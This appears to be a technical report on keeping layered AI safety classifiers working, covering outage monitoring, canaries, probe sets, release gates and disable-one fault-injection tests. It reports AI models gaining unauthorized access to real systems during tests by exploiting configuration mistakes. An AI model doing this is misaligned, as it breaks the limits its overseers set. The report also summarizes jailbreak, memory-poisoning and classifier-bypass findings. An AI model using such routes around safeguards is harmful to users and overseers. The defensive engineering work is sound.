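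On August 5, 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began to be misrouted to servers set up for a new version with a longer context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once). A routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, increased the share on August 29, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4.

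Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and it releases them to small groups first. The company says its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Two other bugs in late August made diagnosis harder because the symptoms differed between platforms. An increase in user complaints prompted the investigation. An operator with a missing guardrail layer would be unlikely to get such complaints.

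If the same fault had sent 0.8% of requests around a classifier with a 99.99% screening target, the burn rate would have been 80, and the one-hour alert would have tripped after about 11 minutes. The canary rule above would have taken about four months on average, because it requires three failures in a row and each canary would have failed about 1.8% of the time instead of 1%. Misrouting on Amazon Bedrock peaked at 0.18%. At that level, the burn rate would have been 18, and the alert would have taken about 48 minutes.

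Routing at Anthropic was also "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A canary that reused one session could therefore keep reaching a healthy server while other users kept reaching faulty ones. Starting a new session for each canary would make the fault easier to find.

After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These evaluations use the live routes, but a small sample can still miss a small fault. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, there is a 45% chance that a test of 100 requests will include none of them. A screening rate calculated from every request doesn't have this sampling problem.

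### From the page to the repair

In a typical design, the page goes to the engineer on call for the serving system. If nobody acknowledges it within five minutes, it goes to a second engineer. If the missing layer is a weapons classifier, the operator would also call a safeguards specialist who can judge how dangerous the gap is. Drills can test whether these pages and calls get through.

Too many pages make people ignore the important ones. According to Google, an engineer can respond with real urgency only a few times a day. Google's Bigtable database team once received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. In August 2026, Anthropic said human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria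 for dismissing warnings. A guardrail operator could require evidence, such as a normal screening rate from an independent count, before anyone closes a page as a false alarm.

The engineer then follows a runbook, a set of written instructions for a particular alert. The engineer first determines which layer is missing, on which surfaces and since when. If a recent change caused the fault, the quickest repair is usually to roll it back. Anthropic did this for two of its three bugs in 2025. As a precaution, it also rolled back one change on Sonnet 4, although it had failed to reproduce the bug on that model. For a linear probe, engineers may have to roll back the probe and the model together.

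If a rollback would take too long, the runbook can include a step for making the affected surface fail closed. This works only if requests still pass through the code that applies the default verdict. Requests that bypass the layer never reach that code, and an app that ignores verdicts may also ignore a default one. In those cases the engineer has to withdraw the model from the surface until someone repairs the fault. The runbook should authorize the engineer on call to do this without waiting for an executive, since the page may come at night.

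Some of the response can be automatic. Google argues that an alert that needs only a robotic response shouldn't page anyone. If a weapons classifier returns no verdicts for a few minutes, a service could automatically close the affected surface, then page an engineer to find the cause and decide when to reopen it. Anthropic has built something similar for its model-testing environments. When a classifier there flags an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

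### Confirming recovery and reviewing the traffic

An alert can clear because the layer is working again or because traffic has moved elsewhere, so the engineer should check several signals before closing the incident. The screening rate should be back at its target on every affected surface, and the version and threshold should match the approved ones. The layer should also be blocking canaries again. Requiring 30 blocks in a row would reject a healthy service about a quarter of the time, while requiring 28 out of 30 would pass it 99.7% of the time if failures were independent.

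Anthropic monitored its fixes for the 2025 quality incident before declaring them successful. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that mitigations for all the identified causes were in place on September 12 and that the incident was resolved on September 17. Anthropic's postmortem gives September 18 as the date by which the routing fix had reached Bedrock. A guardrail operator should confirm recovery on each platform, because a repair may reach some platforms days after others.

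The last step is to review what the service let through. The operator retrieves every request that the layer should have screened, from the start of the outage to the repair, and runs the repaired classifier on the stored text. People then read what it flags and ban accounts where necessary. The outage may have started long before the page. If the service receives a million requests a day and 0.8% go unscreened, the one-hour alert would trip after about 60 unscreened requests. If the gap lasted four months, the classifier would have nearly a million requests to check, and if it flagged one in 2,000, reviewers would have about 500 exchanges to read.

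Anthropic followed a similar sequence in August 2026, after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It paused some evaluations, ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent ones, and resumed testing with new protections. The monitors found no case of a model escaping the company's own sandbox tooling (its isolated test environment), but they found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited.

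Investigators can do such a review only if the text still exists and they are allowed to read it. In 2025, Anthropic found that its privacy controls, which limit when engineers can see users' conversations, made the quality bugs harder to investigate. An operator can decide in advance who may open affected conversations during an incident, and log each access. If a customer's contract forbids storing the text, the operator can still count the unscreened requests and identify the accounts that sent them.

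## Building probe sets and running them in continuous integration

Monitoring can reveal a missing layer only after the fault has reached the live service. CI can catch faults before release, but only those its probe set can expose. A classifier that catches only crude harmful requests would pass a set made up of a few of them, and one that blocks every message would pass a set with no harmless questions.

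### What goes into a probe set

Plainly harmful requests are the easiest probes to write. Any working classifier for their subject should block all of them, so they quickly expose a serious fault, such as a badly wrong threshold. They are poor at revealing a moderate loss of accuracy, because a weakened classifier can still recognize obvious cases.

An operator can write harder probes by varying requests from past incidents. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each misuse case described in its September 2026 threat report. If engineers also added a few probes after each case, CI would show when a later change undid the fix.

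The set also needs harmless requests on the same subjects. When Anthropic tested rapid retraining in 2025, false positives on harder material, such as graduate-level biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Everyday chats about recipes or travel plans would probably not have shown that rise, because classifiers rarely block them.

Engineers should translate each request into every major language the service's users speak, so they can compare results across languages. The probe set should include long conversations, documents and agent tasks as well as single questions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company weighted the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers toward longer agent tasks because these enable widespread abuse. One-line questions would barely test how well the classifiers handle such tasks.

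Part of the probe set must stay out of training, or a classifier could score well by having learned the test items. Splitting the items at random is risky because near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. A split by date imitates conditions after release, when a classifier has to handle attacks written after it was trained.

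Held-out text can still leak into training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's account of a leak involving research transcripts that the company had meant to exclude. Some websites had copied the transcripts before their authors added a marker for filters to find. The filters were also misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several model generations. The same could happen to a set of classifier probes, so engineers should search the training data for the probes' actual text as well as for a marker.

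### Storing dangerous probes

Some probes, and the replies they produce when a layer fails, could help an attacker. Anthropic keeps the details of its weapons threat models internal, and the public version of its May 2025 safeguards report omits information that could help threat actors. The storage rules below are an engineering design.

The operator keeps the probes in an encrypted store, separate from the code that most engineers can read. The CI job gets temporary access and reports only an identifier, a category and a result, such as "probe 412, biology, expected block, got answer". Test software often prints the full input when a test fails, so engineers have to turn that off. A few vetted specialists may open the probes' text, and the store logs each time they do. The job deletes any harmful reply after grading it, unless a specialist needs it to fix the failure.

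Authors can also make the probes less dangerous, because a request has to be recognizably harmful but doesn't have to contain a correct method. Public question sets with the worst material left out can run on ordinary machines, so fewer probes need special handling.

### Anthropic's tests in May 2025

Before releasing its first model under ASL-3 protections, Anthropic ran the candidate classifiers on several sets of biology items. An item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the reply a model had written to it.

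| Test set | Contents | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | Questions from the Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Material from a trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Transformed prompts | About 10,000 versions of 25 harmful questions, altered with known jailbreak techniques | 99.7% |
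| Bug-bounty items | Successful attacks on an early version of the classifiers | 98.3% |

Anthropic did not expect to block all of WMDP or VCT, because both sets exclude the most hazardous material and so lack the questions closest to the threats that the classifiers target. If a release gate required blocking 100% of WMDP, engineers would have to make the classifier block a lot of ordinary biology. The two sets are more useful for comparing classifier versions. A drop in the block rate from 64.6% to 40% after a supposedly minor change would be a reason to investigate.

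The 99.7% figure means about 30 misses in 10,000 prompts. The prompts were about 400 versions each of 25 questions, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated requests would. If all 30 misses came from one question, the classifiers would have missed 7.5% of its versions. Anthropic also removed transformations that were too complex for a helpful-only model (one without refusal training) to answer. That makes sense for the model it tested, but a more capable successor might answer those prompts, so engineers would need to repeat the filtering for each new model.

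An earlier classifier system scored 93.1% on the bug-bounty items, so the miss rate fell by about three-quarters, from 6.9% to 1.7%. This is the most useful comparison in the table for a release decision because both systems were tested on the same items. It would be less useful if the newer classifiers had been trained on those attacks.

### What has changed since

Later figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. Anthropic says its first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a success rate of about 1.4% against their best linear probe on the 7,000 held-out exchanges. That test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even after part of a harmful reply had appeared, so the true success rate may be higher.

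By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning they flag essentially every request in it. A saturated test can still reveal a fault, but it can't show whether a new classifier is better than the old one. These cybersecurity results don't update the 2025 biology figures. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

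Anthropic also tests separately whether its safeguards block harmless work. It sampled cybersecurity sessions from older models' traffic and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. Another test uses an automated attacker that adapts to the safeguards over up to 400 calls, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. A fixed probe set can't adapt, but it is better for comparing two versions because the test is the same every time.

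### Retraining Fable 5's biology classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic updated a Fable 5 classifier, a change that required checks on both harmful and harmless requests. At launch, the classifier had blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%.

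The launch classifier would have scored nearly perfectly on a probe set of only harmful requests, but that set would not have shown that it was turning away people who asked about lab results or symptoms. The 85% figure, in turn, would not reveal missed harmful requests, because a classifier that had simply become lax would also produce fewer fallbacks. Anthropic therefore checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research, such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for good or harm. It did not give a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether misses increased.

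Some expected results have to change along with the classifier. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. When the company narrows this margin, a question about a blood test moves from "block" to "allow", and CI would report the improvement as a failure if the probe set kept the old label. Engineers should relabel such items before they see the new classifier's results, or they may be tempted to relabel its mistakes as correct. The test also has to record which model answered, because a fallback produces a normal reply from Opus 5 instead of a refusal.

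### The release gate

A release gate is a rule in CI that stops a change from going live until it passes certain tests. The table shows one possible design, with the probes chosen to suit each change.

| Change | Main risk | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | New misses or more false positives | Full probe set on the old and new versions |
| Threshold | Too few or too many blocks | New verdicts calculated from stored scores, then a short live run |
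| System prompt or classifier instructions | The model refuses less, or the classifier applies different rules | Short set with several replies per prompt |
| Routing or app code | Requests bypass a layer or the app ignores its verdict | A few probes through every surface in the test environment |
| Base model | Refusals change, or a linear probe no longer fits | Full set with several replies per prompt |

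System prompts are on the list because they can affect safety even when the model stays the same. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the new model's handling of harmful requests. Without them, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An operator that changed only the base model could therefore weaken its refusal layer.

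For routine code changes, CI could run about 300 probes. If each reply took ten seconds and the test system handled 100 at once, the run would take about 30 seconds. A nightly run of 3,000 probes with ten replies each would take about 50 minutes at the same speed. It would include every language and surface, and would catch faults caused by a combination of small changes that had each passed alone. Engineers would run the held-out probes less often, perhaps only before a major release, to avoid tuning the classifier to them.

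The gate should stop a release if the guardrail newly misses any plainly harmful probe or any probe from a past incident. For the other probes, it should stop a release if there is a statistically clear fall in blocking or a rise in false positives above an agreed limit. A probe that returns no verdict should count as a failure. So should an incomplete run, because a broken test that sends no probes will report no misses. Approval should apply only to the exact weights, threshold and prompts that passed, so that changing any of them triggers the tests again.

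If a repair can't wait for the full probe set, the on-call engineer could release it after the short run, with a safeguards specialist's approval and a deadline for completing the other tests. For larger changes, a person also needs to judge whether the probes still cover the risk. Under the rules in Anthropic's May 2025 report, its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews the safeguards before the company deploys a novel model, puts an existing model on a new surface or offers a significantly new form of access, such as fine-tuning.

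### How many probes are enough

Even if a classifier blocks every probe, its miss rate may not be zero. With *n* independent probes and no misses, the upper limit of the miss rate *p* at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

If a guardrail catches all of 300 probes, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. If it catches all of 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%. With one miss, the operator needs about 475 probes to support a 1% limit. The limit for each group depends on the number of probes in that group. If the 3,000 probes consist of 300 in each of ten languages, the operator can claim 0.1% for that mixture but only 1% for any one language.

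The formula assumes that the probes are a random sample of the requests that matter, which hand-written probes never quite are. It also assumes that they are independent. With 400 versions of each question, as in Anthropic's transformed set, even a hypothetical correlation of 0.05 between results for versions of the same question would make 10,000 prompts equivalent to about 480 independent ones. This is why new questions usually add more information than new versions of old ones.

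Comparing two versions takes more probes than catching a total failure. Suppose the old classifier blocks 99% of harmful probes and engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 97% (80% power), using the usual 5% significance level. With a separate set of probes for each version, they need:

n = 7.85 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 765 per version

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Smaller falls are much harder to detect:

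| Blocking falls from 99% to | Probes needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 280 |
| 97% | About 765 |
| 98% | About 2,300 |

Engineers can reduce the number of probes needed by running the same ones through both versions and counting only those whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, a changed probe would be as likely to go from missed to blocked as the reverse. The probability that six changes would all go in the same direction, such as from blocked to missed, is then about 3% (2 × 0.5⁶). If the new version misses everything the old one missed plus another 2% of the probes, about 390 probes give 80% power to detect the decline. The saving is smaller if the new version also blocks some probes that the old one missed.

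Measuring false positives on everyday chats requires a larger sample because they are rare. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless conversations per version if each version is tested on a separate sample, but these conversations are easy to collect and safe to store.

A gate that makes many comparisons will also stop some good releases by chance. If it checks 20 independent categories at the 5% significance level, at least one will appear to have changed in 64% of runs where nothing has. Engineers can set a stricter level for each category or repeat a doubtful comparison on new probes.

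### When the answers vary

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. Suppose a prompt gets past all the layers 5% of the time. The chance that the problem would not appear is 95% in one run and still 60% in ten. Engineers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 20 users sent the same request, the chance that at least one got a harmful answer would be 64%.

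Repeated runs are most useful for testing refusals and the whole service. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score needs only one run per text. Engineers can test an output classifier on stored replies, which removes the model's randomness from the comparison. They need to refresh those replies when the base model changes, because the new model may write differently.

The report should give both the share of replies that were misses and the share of prompts with at least one miss. Ten misses in 1,000 replies might come from ten different prompts or from a single prompt that fails every time, and these need different fixes. Repeated runs of the same prompt don't count as independent probes in the formulas above.

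CI systems often rerun a failed test in case the failure was random, and accept the change if any attempt passes. That is dangerous here because if the service blocks a harmful prompt only half the time, the test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The CI system should retry only after a technical fault, such as a lost connection, and never after a harmful answer.

### Old probes, overfitting and live routing

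A probe set gets out of date as models gain abilities and people find new ways to misuse them. Engineers can add items after each incident and review the whole set every few months. They should run the old and new versions together for a while, so that lower scores on harder new probes aren't mistaken for a decline in the classifier.

Classifiers can also become fitted to a probe set that nobody used for training. Suppose engineers build 20 classifiers that each block 98% of harmful requests, and pick the one that does best on 300 probes. If the classifiers' errors were independent, there would be a 71% chance that the chosen one missed two probes or fewer. It would then appear to block at least 99.3% of harmful requests, but would still block only 98% of new ones.

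Cunningham and colleagues made this kind of choice when they combined classifiers in pairs, picking the weight for each pair that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. Those results may therefore slightly overstate performance. The effect was probably small for their best pair, because equal weights worked almost as well. They also had people attack the finished production system for an estimated 1,736 hours, which provided evidence from outside the test set. An operator without that much help could keep a small sealed set and replace it after a few uses.

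A pass in a test environment does not show whether live requests are routed through the guardrail. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the company's contractor platforms for months. During that time, the classifiers could still have blocked every probe in CI. Operators need to measure screening rates and send canary requests on the live service to find this kind of gap.

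## Testing with one classifier switched off

A service can pass every probe while one of its classifiers does nothing, because another layer may block the same requests. A disable-one test can expose this. Engineers switch off one layer, run the probe set, and count the harmful requests that the remaining layers miss. The result also estimates how well the service would block harmful requests if that layer failed in real use.

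No AI company appears to have published an account of running such a test on a schedule, so the procedure below is an engineering design. In the closest published work, the academic paper *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) switched off parts of BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen AI agents' calls to outside tools.

### The procedure

The test runs in an isolated copy of the service that no user can reach. The copy has the same code, weights, thresholds and prompts as the version awaiting release.

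1. Run the whole probe set with every layer on. This is the control run.
2. Switch off one layer.
3. Prove that the layer is off. Send a canary that only this layer blocks, and check that it gets through. Canaries for the other layers should still fail to get through.
4. Run the same probes again.
5. For each probe, record which layer blocked it, or that none did.
6. Compare the share of harmful probes blocked with a minimum that the team set before the test.
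7. Restore the copy from a saved snapshot and check that the layer blocks its canary again.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for each of the other layers.

Without step 3, a broken switch would go unnoticed. The second run would match the control run, and the team would wrongly conclude that the other layers could replace the one they thought was off. Engineers also need to check that adding the switches hasn't changed the service. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş left every switch unused and got the same decision on each of 25,000 prompts as in an earlier recorded evaluation.

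The snapshot in step 7 matters because a thousand harmful probes could get the test account banned, and later runs would then show too few misses.

Switching off one layer at a time takes *n* + 1 runs for a service with *n* layers, one for the control and one for each layer. Testing every combination of layers on and off would take 2ⁿ runs. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate safety-critical control rooms, has ten optional guardrail layers, so it would need 11 runs for the first method and 1,024 for the second. At 100 seconds per run, the first would take about 18 minutes and the second about 28 hours. Some combinations may be impossible because some of the benchmark's layers depend on others. Switching off one layer at a time doesn't show what happens when two fail together, but engineers can add runs for the pairs that worry them most.

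This procedure doesn't suit every layer. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as a combination of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. Offline detection doesn't block harmful exchanges, so engineers would have to test it by counting how many it later flagged.

### A worked example with 1,000 probes

Suppose a service has an input classifier, a model with refusal training and an output classifier. The team sends 1,000 harmful probes and requires the service to block at least 97% of them with either classifier off, which allows up to 30 misses. These figures are invented.

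| What stopped the probe | Everything on | Input classifier off | Output classifier off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 870 | – | 870 |
| Model's refusal | 70 | 700 | 70 |
| Output classifier | 58 | 282 | – |
| Nothing (misses) | 2 | 18 | 60 |
| Share blocked | 99.8% | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 99.3–99.9% | 97.2–98.9% | 92.4–95.3% |

The service passes with the input classifier off because the whole confidence interval is above 97%. The team should still repair an outage of that classifier quickly, but this result is some evidence that the other layers can compensate in the meantime.

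With the output classifier off, the whole interval is below 97%, so the service fails. The team could make that classifier fail-closed or give it a backup. The team should also read the 58 probes that only the output classifier stopped. If most of them are in one language, for instance, retraining the input classifier on that language might be enough for the service to pass.

With 1,000 independent probes, the whole interval is above 97% if there are 19 misses or fewer, and below 97% if there are 41 or more. With 20 to 40 misses, the interval includes 97%, and the team needs more probes before it can be confident either way.

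The table also shows why block counts are a poor measure of a layer's importance. The input classifier stopped 15 times as many probes as the output classifier, but switching it off added only 16 misses, because the other layers caught 854 of the 870 probes it had stopped. Switching off the output classifier added 58 misses. A team that went by block counts might build a backup for the input classifier rather than the output classifier, whose loss causes more misses.

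### Working out which layer did the blocking

To fill in such a table, engineers need to distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this with stored responses in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their guardrail replaced the model's reply with a fixed message, so they could identify every block by an exact text match. A language model then judged which of the other replies were refusals.

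In one comparison, two guarded systems looked similarly safe, refusing 100 and 91 out of 100 harmful requests. The guardrail produced 99 of the refusals in the first system but none in the second, where the model produced all 91.

The input a layer receives during the test can also distort the count. When Zhang and colleagues gave a guardrail the same disguised prompts as the model, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the model refused another 34 to 44. When they gave the guardrail the plain request behind each prompt, it blocked 98. A guardrail in a live service would never receive the plain request, so each layer in a disable-one test should receive exactly what the serving code would send it.

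A layer may also go untested because an earlier one catches everything first. *MutMem* (2026) describes an attack that planted harmful records in an AI agent's memory. Without defenses, the agent's search selected planted records in 94 of 100 cases. The first defense removed all of them, so a later defense had nothing to catch, and the paper gives no estimate of how well that later defense works. Switching off the first defense would show whether the later one could catch the planted records.

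The results hold only for the kinds of probe in the set. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one filter blocked all 100 prompts from one type of attack and none of the 100 from another. Testing with that filter switched off would show a severe loss of protection against the first type but no loss against the second, so engineers should report results for each type as well as the total.

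### Stored verdicts and real switch-offs

Engineers can estimate the effect of an outage with fewer test runs by reusing stored verdicts. They run every layer on every probe once, without letting any layer stop the request, and save the verdicts. A program then works out which probes would get through with any set of layers off, so one recording covers all 2ⁿ combinations of n layers. Ordinary logs aren't enough, because in normal operation the output classifier never sees replies to requests that the input classifier stops.

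This calculation assumes that the serving code handles a missing verdict correctly. Suppose it contains this invented mistake:

```
check = input_classifier.check(message)    # None if the call fails
reply = model.answer(message)

if check and output_classifier.is_harmful(check.id, reply):
    send(refusal)
else:
    send(reply)
```

The programmer wanted to pass the ID of the first check to the output classifier. But when the input classifier fails, `check` is empty, so the code skips the output classifier and sends the reply. In the worked example, a prediction from stored verdicts would give 18 misses with the input classifier off. Actually switching it off would produce 300, because the output classifier would no longer stop the 282 probes it would otherwise catch. The service would block 70% of harmful probes instead of the predicted 98.2%.

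Faults can also occur between a classifier and the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Anthropic's bug-bounty program for an early version of its classifiers. A participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the serving system that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier's verdicts were correct, so a calculation from stored verdicts would have missed the problem.

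Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sent all 25,000 prompts through the working gateway for each run, because replaying old results would have fixed part of what they wanted to test. They used stored scores only for a simulated cascade with rules they had written themselves, for which the calculation is exact.

The two methods work well together. A team could recompute every combination each night and run the tests with classifiers actually switched off before a release. If the two methods' results differ by more than the model's random variation can explain, the engineers should look for a fault in the serving code.

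### Choosing how the layer fails

A layer can be "off" in several ways, and each tests something different. Deliberately causing such a fault is known as fault injection.

| Injected fault | What the serving code receives | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An error code at once | The default verdict |
| Timeout | Nothing before the time limit | Time limit, retries, circuit breaker and default verdict |
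| Always "allowed" | A normal verdict | The other layers on their own |
| Always "harmful" | A normal verdict | Whether the service enforces the verdict |

In a fail-closed service, an error makes the code refuse every request, so all 1,000 harmful probes would count as blocked even if every other layer were broken. Engineers can use an error to confirm the default verdict, but they need the "allowed" fault to measure the remaining layers. Harmless probes distinguish the two faults, because the service should refuse all of them after an error but answer nearly all of them under the "allowed" fault.

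With the timeout fault, the early probes test the time limit and retries. Probes sent after the circuit breaker trips test only the behavior that follows, so the run needs to be long enough to cover both stages.

The "harmful" fault is a quick test for ignored verdicts. If the classifier labels every message harmful and some probes still get an answer, either those requests are bypassing the classifier or the service isn't enforcing the classifier's verdicts.

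The result can depend heavily on which fault the test simulates. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched off a classifier that judges only BARBICAN's borderline inputs. When they let those inputs continue as allowed, 674 of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed. When they left the inputs without a verdict under the gateway's fail-closed rules, 135 changed. BARBICAN's own fallback treats a missing verdict as harmful, and under that rule only 12 changed.

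A review of 19 layered defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an AI system reads) found that sixteen of the evaluations measured layers by removing or isolating them, but only one fully explained what happened to a removed layer's inputs. Anyone who reports a result with one layer disabled should also state which fault the test simulated.

Cascades make the choice harder. To test an outage of the linear probe in Cunningham and colleagues' production system, engineers must decide how many exchanges to escalate without the probe and how to calculate a score from the larger classifier alone.

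### Chaos engineering and mutation testing

The disable-one test borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see whether a system copes. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe how Netflix does this. Its Chaos Monkey tool shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines. Other experiments delay requests between services, make them fail, or simulate the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region.

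Each experiment starts with a measure of normal behavior. Netflix uses the number of videos customers start each second. In a hypothetical example, engineers make the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped, fail for a small group of users. They predict that this group will start about as many videos as a control group. A disable-one test instead measures the share of harmful probes blocked, and its control is the run with every layer on.

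Basiri and colleagues cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. A missing classifier verdict is a non-fatal error because the service can keep running without it.

Later work on chaos engineering supports two details of the procedure. According to *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a team should agree on its hypotheses before an experiment and not keep changing them. This is a good reason to set the 97% minimum in advance, since a team that had just seen 94% might be tempted to lower it to 93%. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), the team should gain confidence in the system if the prediction holds, and developers should fix the error-handling code if it fails.

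The tests also need repeating. Basiri and colleagues argue that confidence in an old result declines as engineers change the system, so they recommend automating experiments. Netflix runs Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and simulates regional outages once a month. A review also called *Chaos Engineering* (2024) lists automation and continuous integration among the method's five main functions.

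Tests that switch off a classifier should run on an isolated copy of the system, which is safer than using the live one. Basiri and colleagues recommend experimenting on the live system, as Netflix does, because a test environment never reproduces it fully. But a user who reaches a model without its weapons classifier might get dangerous instructions, which is much worse than a Netflix viewer losing a bookmark. Canaries and screening rates can cover the live routes.

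Mutation testing, the other source of the method, checks how well a program's tests catch mistakes. Engineers deliberately add a mistake, known as a mutant, and see whether the tests fail. If the tests still pass, either they are too weak or the changed code has no effect on the result.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied this idea to BARBICAN's borderline classifier by replacing its verdicts with a constant. Always answering "harmful" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, so that constant would have been slightly more accurate in that position than the real classifier. When the constant was "allowed", 140 decisions changed, all for the worse.

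They also found that the classifier had been running with the wrong text-processing setting, which made it worse than random guessing at telling harmful from harmless inputs. Correcting the setting made the classifier useful, but the gateway's overall accuracy fell slightly. About 97% of the inputs that reached the classifier were attacks, and the gateway's fail-closed rules blocked nearly all of them regardless of the classifier's output, so a test of the whole gateway would hardly have revealed the fault.

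This work led to a CI check that fails a build if a constant answer does as well as the real classifier. The check was tested on 42 configurations of a simulated cascade with several deliberate faults. One fault stopped the classifier's "allowed" verdicts from having any effect. The new check detected this fault in all 42 configurations, while an ordinary comparison of the system's accuracy detected it in 20. Monitoring the classifier's own accuracy never detected it, because the classifier itself was working correctly.

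Direct monitoring was better at catching faults inside the classifier. When the researchers reversed the order of the classifier's scores, direct monitoring caught the fault in 36 configurations and the new check caught it in 31. A team would need both tests. The evidence for the new check comes from one research group's simulation and its own gateway.

### What a model without refusal training can show

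Engineers can't switch off refusal training separately from the model, so the nearest substitute is to test a helpful-only model, if the company has one. Running the probes on it shows how much the classifiers catch when the model rarely refuses. It also tests the output classifier on more harmful replies.

In the worked example, the model refused 70 probes with every layer on. A helpful-only variant might answer all of them. If the output classifier stopped 60 of those answers, total misses would rise from 2 to 12, which would show that the classifiers alone could meet the 97% minimum on this set.

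But the variant is a different model. It may write longer or more detailed replies, which could be easier for the classifier to recognize, and a linear probe trained on the released model may not fit the variant. The difference between the two runs is therefore only a rough estimate of what refusal training contributes.

A changed system prompt or a new base model might weaken refusals but would rarely remove them all. Engineers should test for these smaller losses by running the actual release candidate with one classifier off. The helpful-only variant needs tighter access controls than other test models because, with the classifiers also off, it would answer almost anything.

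### Published results with and without safeguards

Sharma and colleagues published a comparison that amounts to half of a disable-one test. They took a random 10% of the prompts from their red-teaming program and measured how many elicited at least half the harmful detail an unguarded model would give.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
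| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Removing the output classifier raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 2%. The table has no figure for removing only the input classifier. In a separate experiment, output classifiers did better than input classifiers on held-out jailbreaks, but this result doesn't show how the whole system would perform with only the output classifier.

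These results are from January 2025 and concern a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for public use. The success rate was low even for the helpful-only model, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of many questions. The comparison is more useful as an example of the method than as an estimate for today's systems.

Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested input and output filters on three unnamed cloud platforms before March 10, 2025. According to Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, the input filters blocked 65, 112 and 114 of 123 harmful prompts. The output filters blocked only two, one and none, but the models themselves had often refused, which left these filters with nothing harmful to block.

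Unit 42 describes running the output filters with the input filters off, but it also says the output counts cover prompts that the input filters had missed. These descriptions conflict, so the figures don't show how well the output filters would have worked alone. The platform with the highest block rate blocked 114 harmful prompts, but it also blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless ones, a considerable inconvenience to ordinary users.

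*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer result. A system with every defense on leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks, but it leaked 23 times without its output filter. The output filter also prevented every leak when it was the only defense, so switching off any one of the other layers would probably not have changed the number of leaks. Those layers did limit how serious the 23 leaks were.

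Recent documents from AI companies include results without safeguards, but these weren't meant to test individual layers. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. This describes what the model could do if all the protections failed, so it doesn't show the effect of removing one layer. Anthropic also compares safeguards between models, and says those on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

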